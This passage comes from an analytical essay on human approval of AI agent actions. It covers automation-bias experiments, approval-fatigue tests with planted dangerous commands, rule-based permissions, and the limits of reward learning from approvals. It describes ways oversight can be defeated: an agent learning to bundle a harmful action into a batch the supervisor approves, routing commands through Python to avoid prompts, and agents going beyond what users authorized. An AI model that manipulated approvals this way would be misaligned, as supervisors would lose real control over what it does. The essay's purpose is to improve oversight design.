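People did feel less responsible with AI and under time pressure. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating fell from 75.2 without AI to 69.1 with it, and from 73.3 with 15 seconds to 70.8 with 4 seconds. The effect sizes, measured as partial eta squared (the share of variation that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside), were 0.25 for AI and 0.18 for time pressure. Salatino and colleagues take the drop under time pressure as support for the idea that pressure encourages overreliance. But people can feel a little less responsible and still make the same choices, and the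 decisions in this study suggest that they did.

A related preprint, *Split-Second Decisions*, comes closer to measuring automation bias because the AI gave military participants some obviously wrong suggestions. AI assistance made people more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations, and time pressure did not increase this effect. Participants also seemed to adjust their sense of responsibility when the AI made a mistake. The two drone studies have very similar designs and may overlap in other ways, so they should not count as two fully independent results.

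To choose the moral scenarios, the researchers first asked five officers to rate 128 situations, according to the preprint's supplement. The officers found 55 of them morally demanding. Five other officers then said whether they would attack in each of the 55, and the researchers kept 15 in which at least one would. This second group chose to attack 20% of the time. The published study also used sets of 15 moral scenarios, and if they were the same ones, its participants attacked three times as often as the second group. In that case, who was deciding would have affected the attack rate far more than whether they had 4 or 15 seconds.

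### Cadets and soldiers who doubted the machine

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. The comparison group came from a 2022 survey in which Horowitz and Kahn gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries.

Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After their first answer, they received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

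In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials (20 of 516) and the public in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). In a regression restricted to trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%).

The two groups had almost the same measured rate of algorithm aversion, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. These figures probably overstate how much good advice people rejected. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions used an AI adviser, which gives about 524 trials. The analysis has nearly as many, 516, so it seems to include trials in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right, saw that the algorithm agreed and kept the answer would count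 as averse. Kahn and colleagues note that the measure can't fully separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was human or AI. Neither factor had a significant effect on the matched public group. Training may explain the difference between the groups, but the cadets were also better at the task from the start, answering 77% correctly in practice compared with the public group's 52%. The regression adjusts for practice scores but not for every other difference between the groups.

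Familiarity with AI may matter too. Across the full sample of 9,000, Horowitz and Kahn found slight aversion among people with the least background in AI and automation bias among those with a little more. The bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

The West Point experiment shows who is more susceptible to bad advice under a time limit, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the limit itself, because the researchers made some rounds harder by shortening the limit and hiding aircraft features at the same time.

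Military trainees in Australia seemed to ignore simulated AI labels altogether. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*) showed 81 trainees video clips of about 20 seconds and asked them to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips carried labels, and some of those labels were wrong. Neither the presence nor the accuracy of the labels had a statistically significant effect on whether trainees made the right decision.

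The participants could see whether a person was holding a rifle or a camera, and the instructions had warned them that the labels might be wrong. The estimates were also imprecise. In one set of clips, the coefficient for correct labels was 0.44 with a standard error of 0.39, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The largest of the military studies is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a close replica of a real AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if the strike would cause high collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) adds that more detailed information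 eliminated the gap and that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

This result is strong evidence against the idea that soldiers approve a strike more readily because a computer proposed it. It is weaker evidence about how often they catch the AI's mistakes. A group could approve 80% of the strikes that human analysts propose and 70% of those an AI proposes, and still approve most of the AI's mistakes. When Schneier (2026) drew attention to the study in *AI for Military Support*, one reader asked whether the personnel might have acted differently without researchers watching, and contrasted the findings with the reports of 20-second approvals in Gaza.

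### How far the differences can be explained

The effect of time pressure probably depends on how much time people have relative to how long a proper check takes. Cutting the time from 25 to 12 seconds made people worse at using advice about vehicles, but drone operators with 4 seconds followed the AI no more than those with 15. A vehicle assignment may take longer to work out than a scenario with a few risks on the screen. None of the experiments directly measured the ratio of available time to needed time.

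The findings conflict partly because the studies measured different outcomes. The same person could call a planning tool more often, use advice less accurately and approve a smaller share of AI-proposed strikes. *Split-Second Decisions* tested the narrower question of whether time pressure makes military personnel follow bad advice more often, and found that it didn't. That finding deserves more weight than general results about workload or trust, although the study used simulated attacks and needs repeating.

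Whether people form a judgment before or after seeing the advice explains some of the remaining difference. The drone operators had reviewed the scenario before they saw the recommendation, and the West Point cadets had already given an answer. Rieger and Manzey found that judging first protected people with an aid from the effects of a shorter time limit. Many approval systems show the recommendation first, because the request contains it. A designer could show the supervisor the picture and ask for her view before revealing what the robot proposes. This would take extra time, but the luggage results suggest that it might be worthwhile.

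Higher stakes may encourage aversion, as the Israeli results suggest, but the pilots in the engine-fire simulation also faced a serious emergency and most complied. People's experience with the machine might explain the difference better. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The West Point advice was wrong at random, and the Australian trainees had a warning. An operator whose system has been right for six months has much less reason to doubt it, so the experiments may understate the bias in regular use.

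### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 Iraq War, US Patriot missile batteries mistakenly shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew members. Citing a British Ministry of Defence report among other sources, Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its "identification friend or foe" system, which distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. They describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid and grew worse because established practice favoured the automated settings.

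According to Jovchevski and colleagues, who draw on a 2004 analysis by the engineer Mary Cummings, the operators showed strong automation bias by following the system's classification of the threat even though they had seen that some of its displays were incorrect. But an organization that trains its crews to leave a system on automatic has made part of the decision before any aircraft appears. More time to decide would have helped only if the crews had felt able to act on their doubts.

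The opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's correct output, has also killed people. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgment. A rule that only told operators to distrust the machine might have helped in 2003, but it would not have prevented the 1988 shootdown.

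### What an agent learns from biased answers

If a developer uses approvals as rewards, both kinds of error become part of the training signal. For example, the patrol robot might make 100 proposals, 90 good and 10 harmful, and get +1 for each approval, −1 for each rejection and 0 if it proposes nothing. The counts in this table are illustrative. To extend the earlier model to good proposals, they assume that the supervisor wrongly rejects 2 in 15 of those she examines.

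| Supervisor | Harmful proposals approved (of 10) | Good proposals rejected (of 90) | Average reward, harmful | Average reward, good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examines three quarters, approves the rest | 4 | 9 | −0.20 | +0.80 |
| Examines one quarter, approves the rest | 8 | 3 | +0.60 | +0.93 |
| Examines one quarter, rejects two thirds of the rest | 3 | 48 | −0.40 | −0.07 |

With the first supervisor, the robot gets more reward for staying silent than for making a harmful proposal. With the second, whose catch rate is only 0.2, a harmful proposal gets an average reward of 0.6, so training would encourage the robot to make it whenever it had nothing better to propose. The third supervisor stops the most harmful proposals, but with her, good proposals get slightly less reward than silence. A robot that learned from her answers might stop asking to lock gates at all, even with an intruder in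 the yard.

The second and third supervisors give the robot equally little help in telling good proposals from harmful ones. The average rewards for good and harmful proposals differ by 1.0 with the first supervisor and by a third of that with each of the others. When a supervisor doesn't examine a request, she gives her habitual answer whether the proposal is good or harmful, so the answer carries no information about quality. In this model, the share of requests she examines determines how well the robot can learn the distinction, and her habit determines whether proposing anything is worthwhile.

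A developer could compensate by changing the penalty. If each rejection subtracted 5 points instead of 1, the second supervisor's answers would average −0.2 for harmful proposals and +0.8 for good ones, the same as the first supervisor's. But with that penalty, the third supervisor's average for good proposals would fall to −2.2, so the developer has to know which kind of supervisor is answering. In the model, the supervisor also stays equally attentive throughout, which is doubtful over 100 prompts.

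None of the experiments above trained the machine on its users' answers, so the effect of human error on the learned policy is calculated here. The calculation also assumes that approval is the reward. If the robot's reward came only from what happened at the gate, it would still lose 20 points for locking out an employee after a mistaken "yes". The supervisor's bias would still leave the employee locked out, but it would not teach the robot that the action was good.

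If the supervisor's mistakes are random, they weaken the signal, and the robot needs several times as many answers to learn the same distinction. More data does not help if she makes the same mistake in the same circumstances. Deadlines may well cause these repeated mistakes, since research summarized by Boussemart and colleagues found that hurried people consistently start by dropping the attributes they consider less important. If the supervisor always skips the badge check when she is short of time, the robot will earn +1 for locking gates on employees as reliably as for locking them on intruders.

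## Approving many actions, one by one or in batches

A supervisor who answers 100 prompts in a shift may examine the last one less closely than the first. A designer can reduce the number of prompts by letting one answer cover several actions, or by having the supervisor set rules before the shift starts.

Suppose the patrol robot needs approval for twelve actions in a night. If it sends a prompt for each, the supervisor gives twelve answers, each based on current information, and the robot may have to wait twelve times. If it submits all twelve as a batch or a plan, it waits once, but she has to decide before seeing how the early actions turn out. A standing rule such as "always allow floodlights" removes the wait, but she sets it before she knows anything about the night.

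*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 deployed agent systems and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent is running. Most of those ask about one command at a time. Devin, a coding agent, instead asks its user to approve a plan and later the finished code. The most common remedy for too many prompts is an "always allow" button, which turns approval of one request into a standing rule. Each click widens what the agent may do without asking, and the survey found no system with a principled way of narrowing it again.

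### A prompt for each action

*Approval fatigue* is the loss of attention that sets in when people have to approve request after request. The largest test of it comes from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never actually ran.

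Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a model that checks actions before they run, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The reviewer stopped 800 commands that a human had approved, while humans stopped 6 that the reviewer had allowed, and 110 got past both. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, about half a percentage point more than the reviewer stopped alone.

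Testers caught a planted dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, rather than following the same people as they tired. Testers who click quickly may also have got through more prompts before the command appeared, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early in a session.

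Anthropic was testing its own product, and a week after publishing the results it began making the reviewer the default for new sessions on most of its plans. The task was also artificial, since the testers had no code of their own to lose and knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. Some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. A developer working on her own company's database might well catch more than 13.6%.

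The 89% may also overstate how well the reviewer catches dangerous commands, because the planted ones were clearly dangerous. An earlier version, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user authorized. In most of the misses that the company examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Willison (2026) accepted that confirmation fatigue is real but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads.

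Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so the groups may have been doing different work.

An independent survey also supports this, though it measures habits more than errors. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reviewing the code afterwards doesn't make up for this, since a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

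Some prompts don't give even an attentive user enough information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, users had switched the prompts off, and 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

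If attention runs out, asking about fewer actions could stop more harm. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with a reviewer whose reliability r depends on ℓ, the number of requests reviewed so far:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a capacity of C requests. After that, its reliability falls by two percentage points with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. With C at 25, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the system sent every action to the reviewer. At the best setting, the system sent 64% of actions and 42% of dangerous actions got through. Turan notes that this pattern follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, so it doesn't show that real reviewers tire. Assuming that the reviewer starts out making no mistakes is also generous, since Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% at their freshest.

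### Approving a plan

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. The company takes this as a sign that people scrutinize plans more.

The two rates are not strictly comparable, partly because a plan contains many actions. Suppose a user objects to 3% of actions, independently of one another, and rejects any plan that contains at least one of them. She would then reject a plan of n actions with probability

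1 − 0.97ⁿ

For 16 actions, this comes to 39%. The same level of scrutiny could therefore produce both figures if a typical plan had about 16 steps, but Anthropic hasn't published the typical length. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for a different one before work begins, while many commands only run a test or open a file and give the user nothing to object to.

A high rejection rate wouldn't show that people reject the right plans, either. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people an AI assistant that planned six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight, and then carried out each plan in a simulation. Three of the plans were flawed. About half the participants could edit the plans, and everyone said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome.

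Among those who couldn't edit, 79% to 97% trusted the flawed plans, depending on the task and the group, and 81% to 97% trusted the correct ones. The simple average is 87% in both cases, so their trust was almost no guide to whether a plan was correct. Some of the trust in the flawed plans was reasonable, because one of them still led to a correct result about three quarters of the time. The comparison is also rough, because the flawed and correct plans were for different tasks.

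When people could edit the plans, the share of correct outcomes for one flawed plan rose from zero to between 10% and 13%. But participants also edited plans without flaws, and average plan quality fell slightly. He and colleagues also found that involvement in both planning and execution increased people's mental load.

A checkpoint partway through is a compromise between approving each step and approving the whole plan. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred intermediate confirmation to a single confirmation at the end. This preference doesn't show that people catch more errors with intermediate confirmation.

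### Rules set in advance

In theory, standing rules avoid approval fatigue because a person can write them before any prompts arrive. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of these, and the other 7 were *overreach*, actions beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

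One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model allowed 8 actions by itself and passed the other 10 to the participant, including all the actions that overreached. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| | Prompt for each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
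|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including rule-setting | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than a prompt for each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between standing rules and automated review was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules cut prompts by about two fifths but didn't reliably save time.

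The rules did little because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which sent the decision back to a prompt. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Rules handled 46 overreach actions without a prompt and blocked 31 of them. All the private-data actions in the simulated day were overreach, so "never" would have stopped them all without blocking any legitimate ones, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

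It's unclear why people who had written rules then approved more at the prompts. They may have felt that their rules already covered the dangerous cases, but the experiment can't confirm this. Yan also added participants to the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment, although the original sample alone gave a similar result, with a gap of 25.0 points. Overreach wasn't always harmful. All 31 participants in this group who received a prompt about calling the airport to confirm the flight approved it, and many may have been glad of the call.

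People in the every-action group blocked about 60% of overreach, over four times the catch rate of Anthropic's testers. They saw only 18 prompts, 7 of which contained something to refuse, and read plain-language descriptions instead of commands. Anthropic's testers had to catch one dangerous command among possibly dozens of harmless ones. People may stay more attentive when prompts are fewer, clearer and more often contain something to refuse, but the studies differ in too many other ways to prove it.

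Experienced users of Claude Code have gone further towards automatic approval. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Five per cent allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules such as "allow anything run with Python", which in practice permit almost as much. The catch rate is zero for everything such a rule covers. An agent trained to finish quickly might learn to use Python for actions that would otherwise trigger a prompt, although none of these studies tested for that.

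A system could also derive the rules from past answers. Yan suggests that if a user keeps approving messages to the same recipient, the system could propose a narrow rule for that recipient and ask the user to confirm it. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because users may approve out of fatigue. They also distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting a whole approach, and a plain "no" doesn't show which one the user means. Both cautions apply equally to a developer who uses approval logs as training data.

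### What one yes teaches a learner

Even a fully attentive supervisor gives a learner less information when she approves or rejects actions as a batch than when she judges them one by one. Suppose the patrol robot has three possible actions for the night. Locking gate 6 is worth +5 to the supervisor, turning on the floodlights is worth +3, and sealing the staff exit is worth −6. She approves any request whose total value to her is at least zero, and the robot earns one point for each approved action.

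If the robot asks about each action separately, she approves the first two and rejects the third. The robot earns 2 points and she gains 8. If the robot submits all three as a batch, she approves the batch because her total is still positive. The robot then earns 3 points and she gains only 2.

| Batch | Value to the supervisor | Answer | Robot's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | +5 | Yes | 1 |
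| Floodlights | +3 | Yes | 1 |
| Exit | −6 | No | 0 |
| Gate, floodlights | +8 | Yes | 2 |
| Gate, exit | −1 | No | 0 |
| Floodlights, exit | −3 | No | 0 |
| Gate, floodlights, exit | +2 | Yes | 3 |

A robot that tried these batches at random would find that the last one earns the most reward. It could learn this without knowing what the supervisor values or intending to deceive her. The single approval rewards sealing the exit as much as locking the gate, so training makes both more likely in a batch of this kind. Since sealing the exit earns no reward alone or with only one good action, the robot would learn to include it only when the other actions are valuable enough for the supervisor to approve the whole batch. This is a simple case of choice shaping, which can also involve changing when a request appears.

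The incentive to bundle depends on what the developer rewards. If the robot earned one point per approved request, regardless of size, it would get 1 point for the batch and 2 for separate requests, so it would learn to split its requests and interrupt the supervisor more often. If its reward were the value to her, it would earn 2 from the batch and 8 from the two good actions alone, so it would have no reason to include the exit.

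A learner that tries to work out the supervisor's values, instead of collecting approvals, has a different problem with batches. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, analyse an agent that acts for H steps and receives feedback only at the end of each of m equal segments. The feedback is either the sum of the segment's rewards, with some noise, or a single yes or no. For a segment whose rewards add up to x, the probability of a yes is

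μ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

This function is steep near zero and almost flat far from it. A segment worth 0 gets a yes 50% of the time and one worth 1 gets a yes 73% of the time, so the learner can soon tell them apart. Segments worth 5 and 6 get a yes 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, so the learner would need many more answers to notice the difference. Long segments can build up large totals, so their answers tend to be nearly all yes or nearly all no.

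Du and colleagues measure the cost as *regret*, the total return the agent loses while learning, compared with the best policy. With yes-or-no feedback, their upper bound on regret contains the factor

exp(H × r_max / 2m)

where r_max is the largest possible reward for a single step. For 12 steps and an r_max of 1, this factor is about 403 with one answer for the whole episode, 7.4 with three answers and 1.6 with twelve. Other terms in the bound also change with m, so these figures don't translate directly into learning time. But a matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth of this kind. With summed rewards, the number of segments hardly matters.

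Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extend both results to problems with too many states to list. They also let the learner choose where to divide the episode, and their analysis gives the best guarantee when the segments are equal. A designer who has to batch requests could therefore preserve much of the information by asking the supervisor for a score instead of a yes or no, if the supervisor can score reasonably accurately.

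Neither paper's learner tries to maximize approvals. Du and colleagues contrast their approach with that of Chatterji and colleagues, whose learner seeks the policy most likely to get a yes. The best such policy may depend on what happened earlier in the episode as well as on the current state. The robot's bundling is similar, because whether sealing the exit benefits the robot depends on how much value the rest of the batch has built up.

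The robot still gains from batching when the supervisor's answer is uncertain. If the supervisor's answers followed μ(x) instead of a strict cut-off, the robot would earn an average of 2.6 points from the full batch, compared with 1.9 from three separate requests.

### Take-it-or-leave-it offers

Economists have described a similar advantage. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a public body, such as a school board, that wants the largest budget it can get and needs a majority vote to pass it. Voters can't amend the proposal, so they must either accept it or reject it and get whatever the law prescribes instead.

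Suppose every voter would ideally spend 100 on schools and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If rejection leaves the budget at 60, voters will accept anything up to 140, so the board proposes 140. If rejection leaves no budget at all, the board can get 200. The proposer gains more when the fallback is worse. In Romer and Rosenthal's example, a highway department wants to replace a bridge, and voters will agree to spend more on a new one if the existing bridge is in worse condition.

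Their model concerns the size of one budget rather than a batch of actions, but the proposer's advantage has the same source. The supervisor gains 8 from the gate and the floodlights, and the robot can use up that gain by adding an action she doesn't want. If rejecting the batch leaves her with 0, she will accept an added action worth as little as −8. If rejecting it leaves the yard unguarded, which she values at −4, she will accept one worth as little as −12.

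What happens when the supervisor doesn't respond can set this fallback. Dropping the whole batch unless someone approves it gives the proposer the most leverage when the supervisor badly needs part of the batch, even though this default seems cautious. Romer and Rosenthal similarly suggest that zero-base budgeting, which requires public programmes to justify their funding from nothing, could strengthen the agencies that control the proposals, because legislators would not want essential programmes to end.

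The model covers only one vote and assumes that the proposer already knows the voters' preferences, which a learning agent would have to discover by trial and error. A supervisor who deals with the robot every night could reject any batch that contains a harmful action, even when the total is positive. She would give up 2 each time, but the robot would then earn nothing for proposing the full batch and 2 points for proposing only the gate and floodlights, so it should learn to leave the exit out. This works only if she notices the harmful action and is willing to lose the good actions for a while.

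### Striking single items

The simplest remedy is to let the supervisor strike individual items from a batch. She strikes the exit and approves the rest, which gives her 8 points and the robot 2, the same as with separate requests. The robot no longer gains by bundling, and each action gets its own feedback. However, she has to make three decisions instead of one.

How much she gets for those extra decisions depends on her catch rate, h. If she always approves the good actions and strikes the harmful one with probability h, her expected gain is

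8 − 6 × (1 − h) = 2 + 6h

A perfect catch rate gives her 8, compared with 2 from the unexamined batch. At 13.6%, the rate of Anthropic's testers, she gets 2.8, and at 5% she gets 2.3. The option to strike items is therefore worth little to someone who has stopped reading them. Having to make more decisions may also lower the catch rate, h.

Checking actions only one at a time can also miss harm that comes from a combination. Opening a file of passwords and uploading a file to a website may each be a normal part of a task, but doing one after the other could leak the passwords. Anthropic says its automated reviewer therefore treats a chain of joined commands as a single action. Other actions are useful only together, such as opening a gate for a delivery and closing it afterwards, and approving just the first would be worse than approving neither. In these cases the supervisor needs to see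 the whole batch, even if she can reject single items.

A spot check would require fewer decisions from her. She would pick one item from each batch at random, examine it properly, and reject the whole batch if that item is harmful. The robot's batch of three would then have a one-in-three chance of earning nothing and would otherwise earn 3 points, an average of 2. Submitting only the gate and the floodlights would also earn 2, so even a small extra penalty for a harmful item would make bundling score worse than leaving that item out. The same holds for any batch size. A batch of n good actions and one harmful one earns n + 1 points with probability n/(n + 1), an average of n, which equals what the good actions earn alone.

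## Corrections that arrive late

When one answer covers a batch of actions, the learner can't tell which action led to it. A late answer causes a similar problem even when it concerns a single action. Suppose the patrol robot takes one step per second and the supervisor presses a "bad" button at second 20. She may be criticizing what the robot is doing then, or a wrong turn at second 17 that she has only just noticed. The problem of matching a reward or criticism to the earlier action that prompted it is called *credit assignment*.

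### Where the delay falls

*Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (Liotet, 2023) classifies delays by what arrives late. With an *observation delay*, the agent chooses its action based on an old state, as when the robot's camera picture is five seconds old. With an *action delay*, the agent sees the present state, but its action takes effect later. With a *feedback delay*, only the reward is late. Waiting for consent is an action delay, since the robot proposes at 02:14:00 to lock gate 6 and the gate locks at 02:14:45. The supervisor's "bad" at second 20 arrives with a feedback delay.

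Constant observation and action delays are equivalent for the learner, and they add up. If a picture is two steps old and a motor responds three steps late, the total delay is five steps. A feedback delay mainly slows learning if each reward is labeled with the action that earned it, because training eventually credits the right action. Without labels, the learner has to guess which action earned the reward. Liotet describes one method for simple problems in which an agent chooses repeatedly from the same few options. The agent repeats one choice for a while, so that any reward that arrives probably belongs to that choice.

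Approval software can avoid guessing which request a late correction belongs to by numbering its requests. *Feedback-Normalized Developer Memory for Reinforcement-Learning Coding Agents* (2026) describes a memory that links the outcome of a software problem to the agent's earlier lookup of that problem. If the outcome arrives with the lookup's number, the memory gives the link a confidence of 1. Otherwise, it picks the best match among recent lookups and sets the confidence to 0.75, a fixed value that doesn't measure how often the match is right.

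A delay inside the agent can also make a correction take effect too late, even when the person made it in time. In *Reactive Reinforcement Learning in Asynchronous Environments* (Travnik, Mathewson and colleagues, 2018), four people pressed a button to stop a robot arm before it crushed an egg. One version of the learning program updated its policy before responding to the button, while another responded first. The version that updated first failed to stop in time more than four times as often, although the experimenters had added only 50 milliseconds to each update.

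### A state that holds the last actions

The standard remedy for a known delay of d steps is to enlarge the state. For an observation delay, *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) defines the *augmented state* at time t as

x(t) = (s(t − d), a(t − d), …, a(t − 1))

The augmented state is the last state the agent has observed, followed by the d actions it has chosen since, where d is the delay in steps. If the robot's last known position is gate 2 and it has since driven five steps east, it can work out roughly where it is now. With only "gate 2" as its state, it could not tell many different situations apart. Standard learning algorithms can use the augmented state without modification and still find the best policy that the delay allows.

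The drawback of augmenting the state is that the number of states grows exponentially with the delay. With 10 states, 4 actions and a delay of 5 steps, there are 10 × 4⁵ = 10,240 augmented states. With a delay of 10 steps, there are more than 10 million.

A robot with a single pending request avoids most of this growth. It only has to track which action it requested and how long ago, so a 45-step wait gives at most 10 × 4 × 45 = 1,800 combinations. If it submitted a new action at every step, each with a 45-step delay, there would be about 10²⁸ combinations.

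Some methods instead predict the present state from the old one. *Mind the Execution Gap* (2026) lists prediction as one of three families of methods, alongside augmented states and techniques for delays that vary or are only partly visible. Liotet proves that longer delays lower the best return an agent can reach, but notes that a delay need not lower it in a fully predictable environment. The robot can predict its own movements quite well, but not an intruder's.

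Human response times vary and may depend on the request, since a dark picture takes longer to judge than a clear one. In 2023, Liotet knew of no reinforcement learning work on delays that depend on the state or the agent's own action. An augmented state also doesn't identify which action a late "bad" refers to.

### Spreading feedback over recent actions

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, addressed that problem with TAMER, a framework in which a person trains an agent by signalling approval or disapproval. The agent fits a model, H(s, a), of the feedback the trainer would give to action a in state s, and picks the action with the highest predicted feedback. It doesn't add up later rewards, because the trainer is assumed to have already considered the action's later effects.

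According to Knox and Stone, people can label single actions if several seconds pass between steps, but not if the agent takes several steps per second. At that speed, TAMER divides the credit among the actions in a short window before the signal. If there is no signal, TAMER leaves the model unchanged, because the trainer may have stopped watching. The code editor described earlier instead counts ten seconds without an acceptance as a rejection.

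Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, combined this model with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the return, Q(s, a), from taking each action. Their agent picks the action with the highest value of

α_q × Q(s, a) + α_h × H(s, a)

The weight on human feedback, α_h, shrinks during training, so the trainer guides the early exploration and the ordinary reward gradually takes over.

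In a test in a small maze, a simulated trainer gave the agent +1 when it moved closer to the goal and −1 otherwise. The signal came at once with probability 0.3, one step late with probability 0.6 and two steps late with probability 0.1. An agent that credited each signal to its newest action would therefore be right only 30% of the time. If it moved towards the goal and then away from it, and the +1 for the first move came one step late, it would credit that +1 to the second move.

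DQN-TAMER applies each signal to all the recent actions that could have caused it. The action that did cause it is always among them, and over many attempts the actions around it change, so the credit they wrongly receive should tend to cancel out. This wouldn't help if the same two actions always occurred together.

When feedback was immediate, a standard DQN agent learned better with the trainer's signals as part of its reward. When feedback was delayed, it did only about as well as an agent without a trainer. Late signals in the maze were thus more useless than harmful, although Arakawa and colleagues write that feedback can have a wholly negative effect if an agent treats late signals as immediate. DQN-TAMER did better than both agents even though it assumed the wrong delay probabilities. But the simulated delays never exceeded two steps. A robot that took one step per second and waited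 45 seconds for feedback would have to spread each signal over dozens of actions.

### One error, two corrections

A supervisor can also take the controls. In *imitation learning*, an agent learns to copy what an expert does in each state. In a version called HG-DAgger, the agent drives while the expert watches and takes over when she sees fit. Training then adds her actions to the examples the agent copies, so the moment she takes over determines which states have an example.

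*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) illustrates this with a robot that veers off its path towards a tree. Suppose the patrol robot starts to drift at step 5 and moves 10 centimetres further from the middle of the path each step. The tree stands just over 2 metres from the middle. An attentive supervisor takes over at step 8, and a distracted one at step 25.

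| Steps | Takeover at step 8 | Takeover at step 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Robot drives correctly; no demonstration | Robot drives correctly; no demonstration |
| 5–7 | Robot drifts to 30 cm; no demonstration | Robot drifts to 30 cm; no demonstration |
| 8–24 | Supervisor steers back from 30 cm, then returns control | Robot drifts on to 2 m; no demonstration |
| From 25 | Robot drives | Supervisor brakes and swerves away from the tree |

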